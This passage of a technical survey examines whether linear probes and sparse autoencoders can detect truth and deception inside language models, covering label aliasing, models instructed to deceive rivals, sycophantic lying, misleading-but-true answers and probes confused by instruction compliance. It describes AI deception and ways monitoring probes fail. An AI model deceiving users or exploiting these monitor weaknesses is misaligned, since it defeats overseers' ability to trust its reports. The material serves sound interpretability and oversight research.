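Under perfect aliasing, the ally rounds do not determine what a probe will do in rival rounds, so a probe trained on honest rounds can still track the truth. In the models with near-zero scores at the final layer, the same training procedure produced probes with a perfect AUROC for truth at earlier layers. Two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, had scores of 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer. In Jayabahu's tests, neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted the probe's behaviour across models.

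#### What the second probe found

The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, and the additional examples were labelled rival rounds. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so the result shows that a linear probe can recover the secret bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The test sets were also small, with about 150 rival rounds each. By the rule of three, even a probe with a fixed cut-off and no errors on 150 rounds could be wrong on as many as 2% of new ones.

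A more serious limitation is that the prompt contains the secret bit. The second probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt carried forward through the layers, rather than anything the model has computed or represents as true. The probe could recover the bit perfectly as early as the fourth layer, which fits this explanation.

Jayabahu tried a harder version in which the model had to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of round scored no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested reliably deceived rivals in this version, so the near-zero score from the main experiment has not yet appeared in a case where the model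 has to infer the truth.

Recovering the bit also does not show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations along the second probe's direction, at most two of 1,000 false answers became truthful. In a model instructed to deceive, pushing along the first probe's direction changed the answers much more than pushing along the second's, even though the second probe was better at identifying the truth. These pushes were the same in every round, so they could have favoured one answer without affecting any representation of the secret bit.

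#### Frozen and refitted probes

Aliasing can also mislead researchers who compare a model under different conditions. Jayabahu tested 15 differently worded instructions for handling rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the model's weights. The instructions ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a strict order to lie. Researchers can compare the instructions by training a new probe on the ally rounds for each one, or by training one probe under a reference instruction, freezing it, and using it for the other 14.

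The frozen probe's AUROCs for truth in rival rounds ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the lowest refitted scores would suggest that some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. Under one instruction, the refitted and frozen probes were both right on every held-out ally round, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival rounds, so they disagreed about nearly every comparison between those rounds.

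Differences in behaviour did not explain the refitted scores. Two of the instructions each led the model to deceive rivals about 80% of the time, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Reporting both frozen and refitted probe scores is safer than reporting either alone. Jayabahu also took directions that had recovered the stated bit and tested them on rounds where a model had to infer it. On one model the frozen directions scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000. A frozen probe may score low because the information has moved to another direction, and a refitted probe may score low because training has settled on another property.

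#### When the labels almost always agree

Perfect aliasing is the extreme case of a common problem. Researchers often train deception probes by giving a model an honest instruction in half of the examples and a deceptive one in the other half, and labelling each example by its instruction. The resulting probe might detect the deceptive instruction or the lie. If $d_h$ is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction, and $d_d$ the rate under the deceptive one, the two labels agree with probability

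$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

when every example gives the model a simple choice between the truth and a lie. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma always followed both instructions, so $\gamma$ was 1 and the two labels were perfectly aliased. With a gentler deceptive instruction it lied 89% of the time, and the labels agreed in about 94.5% of examples.

Researchers can use only the examples in which the labels disagree to distinguish the two interpretations. To expect 25 of them, a researcher needs about 500 examples when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. When $\gamma$ is 1, no number of examples is enough. The better a model follows its instructions, the harder it is to find out whether a probe trained this way detects lying.

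In one test, Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value, so the model was not lying in any example. Probes still distinguished the deceptive instruction from the honest one, with AUROCs between 0.989 and 1.000, so they were detecting something other than lying. Part of this success came from test examples sharing rounds with training examples. When Jayabahu held out whole rounds and wordings, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.95.

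To distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give, a researcher needs examples in which she knows the truth and the model is supposed to deceive. She can produce as many as she likes in a game with a secret bit, but she may have none if she wants to monitor a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving anyone.

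## How well do truth and deception probes carry over to new situations?

With ordinary sentences, unlike in a game with a secret bit, a researcher has to think of each property that correlates with truth, then find false sentences that have it or true sentences that lack it. Researchers have done this since 2023, and many probes that seemed to detect truth have turned out to detect something else, such as close association between words or obedience to an instruction.

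These failures fit two explanations. A language model may have no single direction that tracks truth, only local ones that agree on easy sentences. In that case, a probe should keep failing on each new kind of sentence until it is trained on that kind. Alternatively, there may be a general direction that probes miss because truth is correlated with other properties in their training sentences. If so, a probe trained on sentences that break those correlations should also work on kinds of sentence it wasn't trained on.

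### Negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reported an early success. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions, and ran them through OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta. They trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Memorising facts about animals would not help the classifier judge statements about chemical elements, so good results on a new topic suggested that it had learned something more general.

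Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B, a larger Meta model. The classifier labeled 69% to 97% of statements correctly on topics left out of its training, though these figures are the best of ten attempts for each topic and layer. They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated statements about science, about half of which were true, accuracy fell to 37% to 41%.

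Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in its training data. The results do not fit one obvious candidate, close association between words, very well. If the classifier had relied on word association and ignored the negation, its accuracy should have fallen from about 82% on the plain statements to about 18% on the negated ones.

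Adding more training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new classifiers on the plain versions of all the test statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose to between 53% and 60%. But the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a classifier could do well in training by treating them as exceptions.

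### A method without labels

Labels have a further drawback, which is that people can only label statements whose truth they know. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find truth without them. Take a yes-or-no question $i$ and write it out twice, once followed by "yes" ($x_i^+$) and once followed by "no" ($x_i^-$). Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities that a truth probe assigns to them should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues trained a probe $p$ to minimise

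$$\sum_i \left[\left(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right]$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain predictions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues also subtracted each group's average activation so that the probe could not just detect the word "yes".

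Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that this loss does not favour truth over other properties. Choose any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a European city. Let $g_i$ be 1 if question $i$ has it and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe with

$$p(x_i^+) = g_i, \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - g_i$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A truth probe that gives a probability between 0 and 1 on any question would have a higher loss.

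The proof allows the probe to be any function of its input, but Burns and colleagues used a linear one. A linear probe could detect European cities this way only if the model had a direction along which activations are high for European questions followed by "yes" and for other questions followed by "no". A model may not have such a direction for every property. So the proof shows that a low loss is not evidence of truth, but not that a linear probe is equally likely to find any property. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested this method and reported that, like Azaria and Mitchell's, it failed to generalize in very basic ways.

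### Two directions for true and false

Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for plain sentences reverses on negated ones in early layers suggested a more specific explanation. According to Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, truth affects activations along two directions. A general direction, $t_G$, separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, $t_P$, depends on polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, the activation for a sentence is

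$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. So $t_P$ tracks whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. For city sentences, this is nearly the same as whether its words often appear together.

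The formula predicts when a probe trained only on affirmative sentences will fail. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gives $2(t_G + t_P)$. On negated sentences, truth moves the activation along $t_G - t_P$ instead. If the two directions are at right angles, the difference in score between true and false negated sentences is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

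*Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al.) reports that several models represent truth along two directions. $t_G$ separates true from false statements in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated, while $t_P$ reverses for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum of the two. It works on negated sentences if $t_G$ is longer, ranks false ones above true ones if $t_P$ is longer, and does no better than guessing if the lengths are equal. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences in the training data, the $t_P$ terms cancel and only $t_G$ remains. The paper's classifier labeled 94% of simple statements correctly and reached 95% accuracy on more complex lies.

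Later measurements across layers fit this prediction closely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain city sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, $t_G$ was dominant, and probes trained the same way also worked on negated sentences.

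Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern belongs to a transitional stage of the model's processing. This is evidence for a general direction, which appears in the middle layers and which researchers can find in earlier layers by balancing the training sentences.

### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to tell whether a statement is true. Their simplest statements gave one fact about one city. Others joined two such facts or claimed that exactly two cities from a list of five were in Germany. Another set gave sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, with one, two or three operations.

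Some probes carried over surprisingly far. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation separated true from false statements about cities, including negated and joined ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Sums and city sentences share almost no vocabulary, so the probe cannot have relied on particular words.

The same probe did much worse on sums with two operations and even worse on sums with three. Similarly, when the task was counting cities, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, close to guessing, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

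This could be because the model uses separate directions for separate tasks, or because it never computed whether the statement was true, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. Poulis and colleagues reply that the score of 0.82 shows that the activations did contain information about the longer lists. But they did not check whether the model could answer the questions, and they acknowledge that their probes may have picked up other properties that correlated with the labels. A better test would use only statements that the model can correctly classify as true or false.

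Changing the statements can also weaken a probe. The 2025 study *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested classifiers such as Azaria and Mitchell's on altered versions of true and false statements. According to its title, their success comes from "superficial resemblance".

### Instructions to deceive and the wish to please

To detect lies, a probe has to work on text that the model writes itself, possibly while following an instruction or pursuing a goal, because a false statement that a researcher types into a prompt is not a lie by the model. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several probes for this purpose. They trained one by adapting a method by Andy Zou and colleagues, in which the model processes the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. Because all the facts are true, the labels depend only on the instruction.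 They trained another probe on short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive somebody.

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. A car dealer who is asked whether a car has been in a crash might reply that it passed its inspection last month, which is true but misleading. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

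Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods scored only about 0.55 in the tests of sycophantic lying in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.

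This low score may be partly due to errors in the labels, which are correct only if the model still represents its original answer as true. A person who changes her answer because a mathematician disagrees with her may have changed her mind, in which case she isn't lying.

Training a model to hold conversations seems to contribute to the problem. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it. Training a model to please its users may therefore have moved sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods, although even 0.74 would be too low for a reliable detector.

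#### Comparing the directions themselves

Some researchers have compared truth probes by the angle between their directions, but this can be misleading because probes with very different directions can rank activations in the same order. For example, if activations vary only in their first entry, the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) give the same ranking, although they point almost opposite ways. Waïss Azizian and colleagues found in 2025 that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which does not by itself show that the network represents truth separately for each task.

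*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this with a similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset performed on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

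The high figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. A probe that scores those examples much as an accurate probe does will usually classify them well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work in a situation for which they have no labels.

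The researchers also looked for general and local directions separately. They trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the directions that several datasets shared, they still found others that worked well on one dataset but hardly better than chance elsewhere. They argue that directions range from fully general to dataset-specific, with others in between, and that a probe trained on one dataset can mix several of them.

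### What a character believes

The text before a sentence can also change a truth probe's score. Stefan Schouten and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a premise could do this, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2026 that truth representations could change greatly during a conversation. Such changes are not necessarily errors, because after a story in which Paris is the capital of Peru, a high score on "Paris is in Peru" might represent what is true in the story.

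If probes track truth in the story, they should also follow the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether. They also wrote false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

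Sturgeon and colleagues then made Llama-3.3-70B adopt each character and measured the scores of a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. The scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones. In one method, they trained the model further on 300 questions answered in character. Afterwards it nearly always gave the character's name, birthplace and occupation as its own, but scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When told that many experts disagreed, the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time.

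Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, had a much larger effect. Such training can make models behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained this way, scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28. When challenged, the model defended 56% of false claims from a wider set.

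Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's output much more than what it represents as true. The characters' beliefs averaged 0.43 after the in-character training, which implies an average of about 0.38 before it. This small rise supports their conclusion, but a probe that tracked only truth should have scored the beliefs near 0. The probe may be partly detecting how plausible a statement sounds, since these beliefs once seemed reasonable to educated people. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

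The probe's scores also only weakly predicted how the model would behave. Among the characters' false beliefs, the model was more likely to defend those with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.21. A more elaborate form of character training raised the scores of the character's beliefs by only 0.12, yet it led the model to defend 62% of them, a larger share than the misaligned model defended of its own false claims.

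### A stress test with conspiracy theorists

Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model statements to read, so their results do not show how probes respond to falsehoods that it writes itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested such falsehoods in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They put 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, to Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. This produced 8,916 answers, half of them true.

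Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting which instruction the model had received.

To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's instruction, so the conspiracy theorist sometimes said that the Moon landing was real. Several probes did much worse, and two that had scored 0.86 or above fell below chance. Inserting a reply that the model would not have written might have caused the drop by itself, so they also tried placing both answers after the helpful assistant's instruction instead. Most probes did better there than under the character's instruction, so unusual text alone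 does not explain the drop.

#### Three correlates of truth

A true answer from a helpful assistant is usually probable, follows its instructions, and agrees with the beliefs of the character it is playing. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote a test for each of these correlates in which it always favours the wrong answer:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, mostly answered incorrectly, another wrong answer is far more probable than the right one.
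- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions allow it to agree or disagree with her. The two answers for the probe to compare are 42 and 13.
- **Instruction compliance.** The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones.

On each test, a probe that tracked truth would have an AUROC of 1, and a probe that tracked only the correlate would have an AUROC of 0. The results for Llama include a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these confusions:

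| Training data for the probe | Answers after their own instructions | Both answers after the character's instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements written as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
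| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all five earlier probes in the table ranked wrong answers with the right brackets above right answers with the wrong brackets, in some cases almost every time. Answers that follow the formatting rule may also be more probable, but likelihood cannot fully explain these rankings, because two of the probes had perfect scores on the likelihood test.

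A probe of the kind that had detected Anthropic's hidden triggers also did badly. It was built from the model's "yes" and "no" to a single question, and it scored 0.549 on the answers after their own instructions, barely better than guessing.

#### Building a better probe

The new probe is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated form. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions in which an instruction forces the wrong answer. For example, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest, although it broke the instruction and the model gave it less than 1% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". As a result, truth no longer coincided with compliance or likelihood in this part of the training data.

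Changing one element at a time showed which parts of the design mattered. An older probe, trained on plain statements without the chat format, scored 0.628 on the characters' answers when it read the activation at the last word or punctuation mark. Reading the marker that closes the model's reply instead raised this to 0.900 with the same training statements, so some earlier failures came from reading the activation at the wrong position. The forced questions then raised the score to about 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

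The perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these correlates in mind. The characters provide a better test, since the training data contained no conspiracy theorists or medieval physicians. The new probe's average score stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models, whichever kind of instruction preceded the answers. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the instruction to be a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books.

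There are probably other correlates that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction. Something other than the three known correlates must have reversed its ranking.

### One direction or many?

The new probe's success on unfamiliar characters is the best evidence so far for a general truth direction. If truth had a separate direction in each kind of situation, training on questions about chemical symbols should not have helped a probe judge a medieval physician's claims about bleeding. The transfer from sums to city facts also supports a general direction. Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on more than 40 datasets carried over well to other tasks, whereas probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy.

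A probe that works on everything in its training data is much weaker evidence. Suppose that a model has three separate directions for the truth of statements about cities, sums and novels, all at right angles, and that each kind of statement varies with truth only along its own direction. Their sum,

$$w = u_{\text{cities}} + u_{\text{sums}} + u_{\text{novels}}$$

separates true from false statements of all three kinds, since the two irrelevant directions add nothing to the difference in score. A researcher who trained on all three would find an apparently general direction even though the model had none. She could expose it by testing the probe on a fourth kind of statement, such as recipes.

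This possibility weakens the case for a general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where the researchers tested the jointly trained probe on new examples of the same kinds it was trained on. They suggest that their general directions may be combinations of local ones. They also pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along these directions. Most of the local directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it.

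Researchers also disagree about which property the general direction should track. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which a user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The paper counts true statements there as lies because the user expects falsehoods. For their forced questions, von Klinski and colleagues instead count the true answer as honest even when the instructions demand a false one. Both groups trained probes that fitted their labels well, so the activations evidently contain enough information to support either choice. Finding a direction that fits the labels therefore does not show whether it represents truth or honesty towards the user.

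Even the new probe may not represent truth. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions the models answered correctly as helpful assistants, because they wanted to know whether a probe could recover what a model already knew. Truth and the assistant's usual answer therefore had the same labels in every example, another case of perfect aliasing. To separate them, a researcher would need questions the assistant gets wrong. If a model ordinarily says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its usual answer should give "Sydney" a high score, while a probe for truth should give it a low one. Von Klinski and colleagues set out to detect the usual answer, which may be the more useful target for catching lies, since a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer is not lying.

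## Does finding features without labels avoid the problem?

Aliasing arises because a probe learns from labels, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't need. Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from ordinary text, then interpret the directions it finds. But they usually do this by reading a small number of texts. The directions also depend on the training text, the size of the dictionary and even the random numbers used to start training.

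### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder first computes a strength for every latent in its dictionary. For latent $j$, the encoder scores the activation $h$ along a direction $e_j$, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$z_j = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

The dictionary holds a second direction, $d_j$, for each latent. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

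$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training adjusts the directions and constants to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many recent designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest latents.

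Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as $1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$ or as $2\,d_3$. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower with $d_3$.

Real dictionaries also have more directions than the activations have entries. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 entries. Researchers use such large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This can work if only a few of the properties are present at once.

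Researchers choose the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, and the features it favors may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose the network represents "French" along $d_1$ and "city" along $d_2$, and later layers use the two separately. If French cities come up often in the training text, the autoencoder can lower its loss by using a single latent for "French city".

### Naming a latent from twenty texts

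Suppose the researcher trains an autoencoder on 100 million tokens of web text, and one latent is active on one token in a thousand, or 100,000 tokens in all. She sorts these activations by strength and reads the 20 strongest. In every one, somebody is correcting a mistake, as in "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it is Canberra", so she labels the latent "false statement".

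She has read only the 20 strongest activations, which are 0.02% of the total. If she had drawn 20 at random and all of them had fitted the label, she could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the rest were exceptions. She can't set any such limit from the 20 strongest, because they are not a random sample. Weaker activations might come from recipes that warn against confusing baking soda with baking powder, in which case "contrast" would be a better label.

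She also hasn't looked at any text on which the latent was inactive. It may stay at zero for false statements that nobody corrects, and she couldn't discover this by reading more of the texts that activate it. The latent may also respond to something else in other kinds of text, such as code comments that mark a function as obsolete.

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in BERT. A unit would seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

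Sparse autoencoders often produce cleaner units, as intended, but not always. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, both robots from the *Transformers* franchise. A researcher whose sample contained only mathematical text would have given the latent a misleadingly narrow name.

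#### Testing the label on new texts

Because dictionaries are so large, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description to use as the label. They then gave a second copy of the model the label and 100 test texts. Half of these activated the latent, at various strengths, and half were random texts that did not. The label's score was the share of texts for which the second copy correctly predicted whether the latent was active.

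This test covers the weaker activations that the top 20 leave out, but it is poor at finding cases the latent misses. If one text in 10,000 contains a false statement, 50 random texts will almost certainly contain none, so a latent that missed nearly all false statements could still get a perfect score.

A label can also score well while fitting far more texts than the latent is active on. Suppose a latent is active on 100 texts out of a million, and its label gives the right prediction for 90% of the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones. The label then fits 90 of the active texts and about 100,000 of the inactive ones.

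To find missed cases, a researcher has to start from texts known to have the property. Peng and colleagues did this with labelled sets of spelling prefixes, cities and biological species. For each property, they chose the latent and cut-off that best matched it on one part of the set, then tested the match on the rest.

### Splitting and absorption

One of their properties was beginning with the letter "a". The table shows how often the latent that best matched this property was active on four groups of inputs, in dictionaries of three sizes.

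| Latents in the dictionary | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. Researchers call it splitting when narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad one. In absorption, the broad latent remains but is inactive in some cases that a narrower latent covers. Someone labelling the middle latent from its strongest examples might well have written "begins with a", which would have been wrong for three-quarters of the "ab" inputs.

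The cause is the same as with "French city". One latent that combines "begins with a" and "begins with ab" uses less of the limit on active latents than two separate ones. Peng and colleagues predicted from this that the broad latent would return once the dictionary had room for everything, and in the largest dictionary it did. They also found that the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest. So the broad latent vanished because of the autoencoder's limit on active latents, but a researcher with only the middle dictionary could easily have concluded that the network had no such direction.

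### Which properties get a latent?

An autoencoder can lower its loss more by learning a common property than a rare one. To see how much this matters, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. The most frequent directions appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

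Four autoencoder designs, each trained with exactly 3,200 latents, all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most frequent, and the best recovered 43%. Even when every direction was equally frequent, one design accounted for about two-thirds of the variation while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 directions, and another recovered nearly all of them. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using directions other than the true ones.

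Peng and colleagues have a theorem that relates a property's frequency to the size of dictionary it needs. It assumes that every activation really is a sum of a few directions from some fixed list, which they call atomic. Rank these from the most frequent to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which the $i$-th is present. A dictionary with $m$ latents is then sure to recover direction $i$ if

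$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all properties ranked too low to fit in the dictionary, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. The theorem also requires that the autoencoder has close to the lowest possible loss and the right number of active latents, and that no property always accompanies another. A second version relaxes the last condition to allow broad and narrow properties such as "a" and "ab".

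Suppose frequency falls with the square of the rank, so that the tenth property is a hundredth as common as the first. The sum is then roughly proportional to $1/m$. To guarantee a latent for a property ten times rarer, a researcher needs a dictionary ten times larger. The guarantee is conservative, and in Peng and colleagues' simulations the autoencoders recovered many more directions than it covers.

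Rare states are a particular problem for safety research. A state that is active only when a model tries to deceive someone could be extremely rare in ordinary text, so finding no latent in the dictionary that seems to represent it is weak evidence that the model has no such state.

#### Do the same latents turn up again?

If atomic directions exist, dictionaries of different sizes should share the frequent ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on activations from 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, and more frequent latents were more likely to have one.

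They also trained autoencoders on different collections of text, for example one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match in the other dictionary. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was never above 15%.

These results count against the common view that latents are mostly accidents of training. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. Few of the matches can be due to chance, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. But two directions 45 degrees apart can respond quite differently to the same text, and in every comparison between collections, at least two-fifths of the directions had no match even by this standard. Peng and colleagues also note that their predictions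 need testing on activations inside a language model, where most researchers use sparse autoencoders.

### Would a second training run agree?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello measured the size of these differences. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. They paired each latent in one run with its closest counterpart in another.

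Two runs can learn similar dictionaries but still represent the same activation with different latents. The paired directions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.81. But for a given activation, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run were also active in the other, or about 40% of those active in either.

With the small dictionary from earlier, an autoencoder that may use two latents can rebuild (1.2, 1.6) from $d_1$ and $d_2$ or from $d_3$ alone. The activation gives no reason to prefer either description. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, whatever encoder a researcher trains, a different one does equally well and activates different latents.

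#### A theorem about agreement

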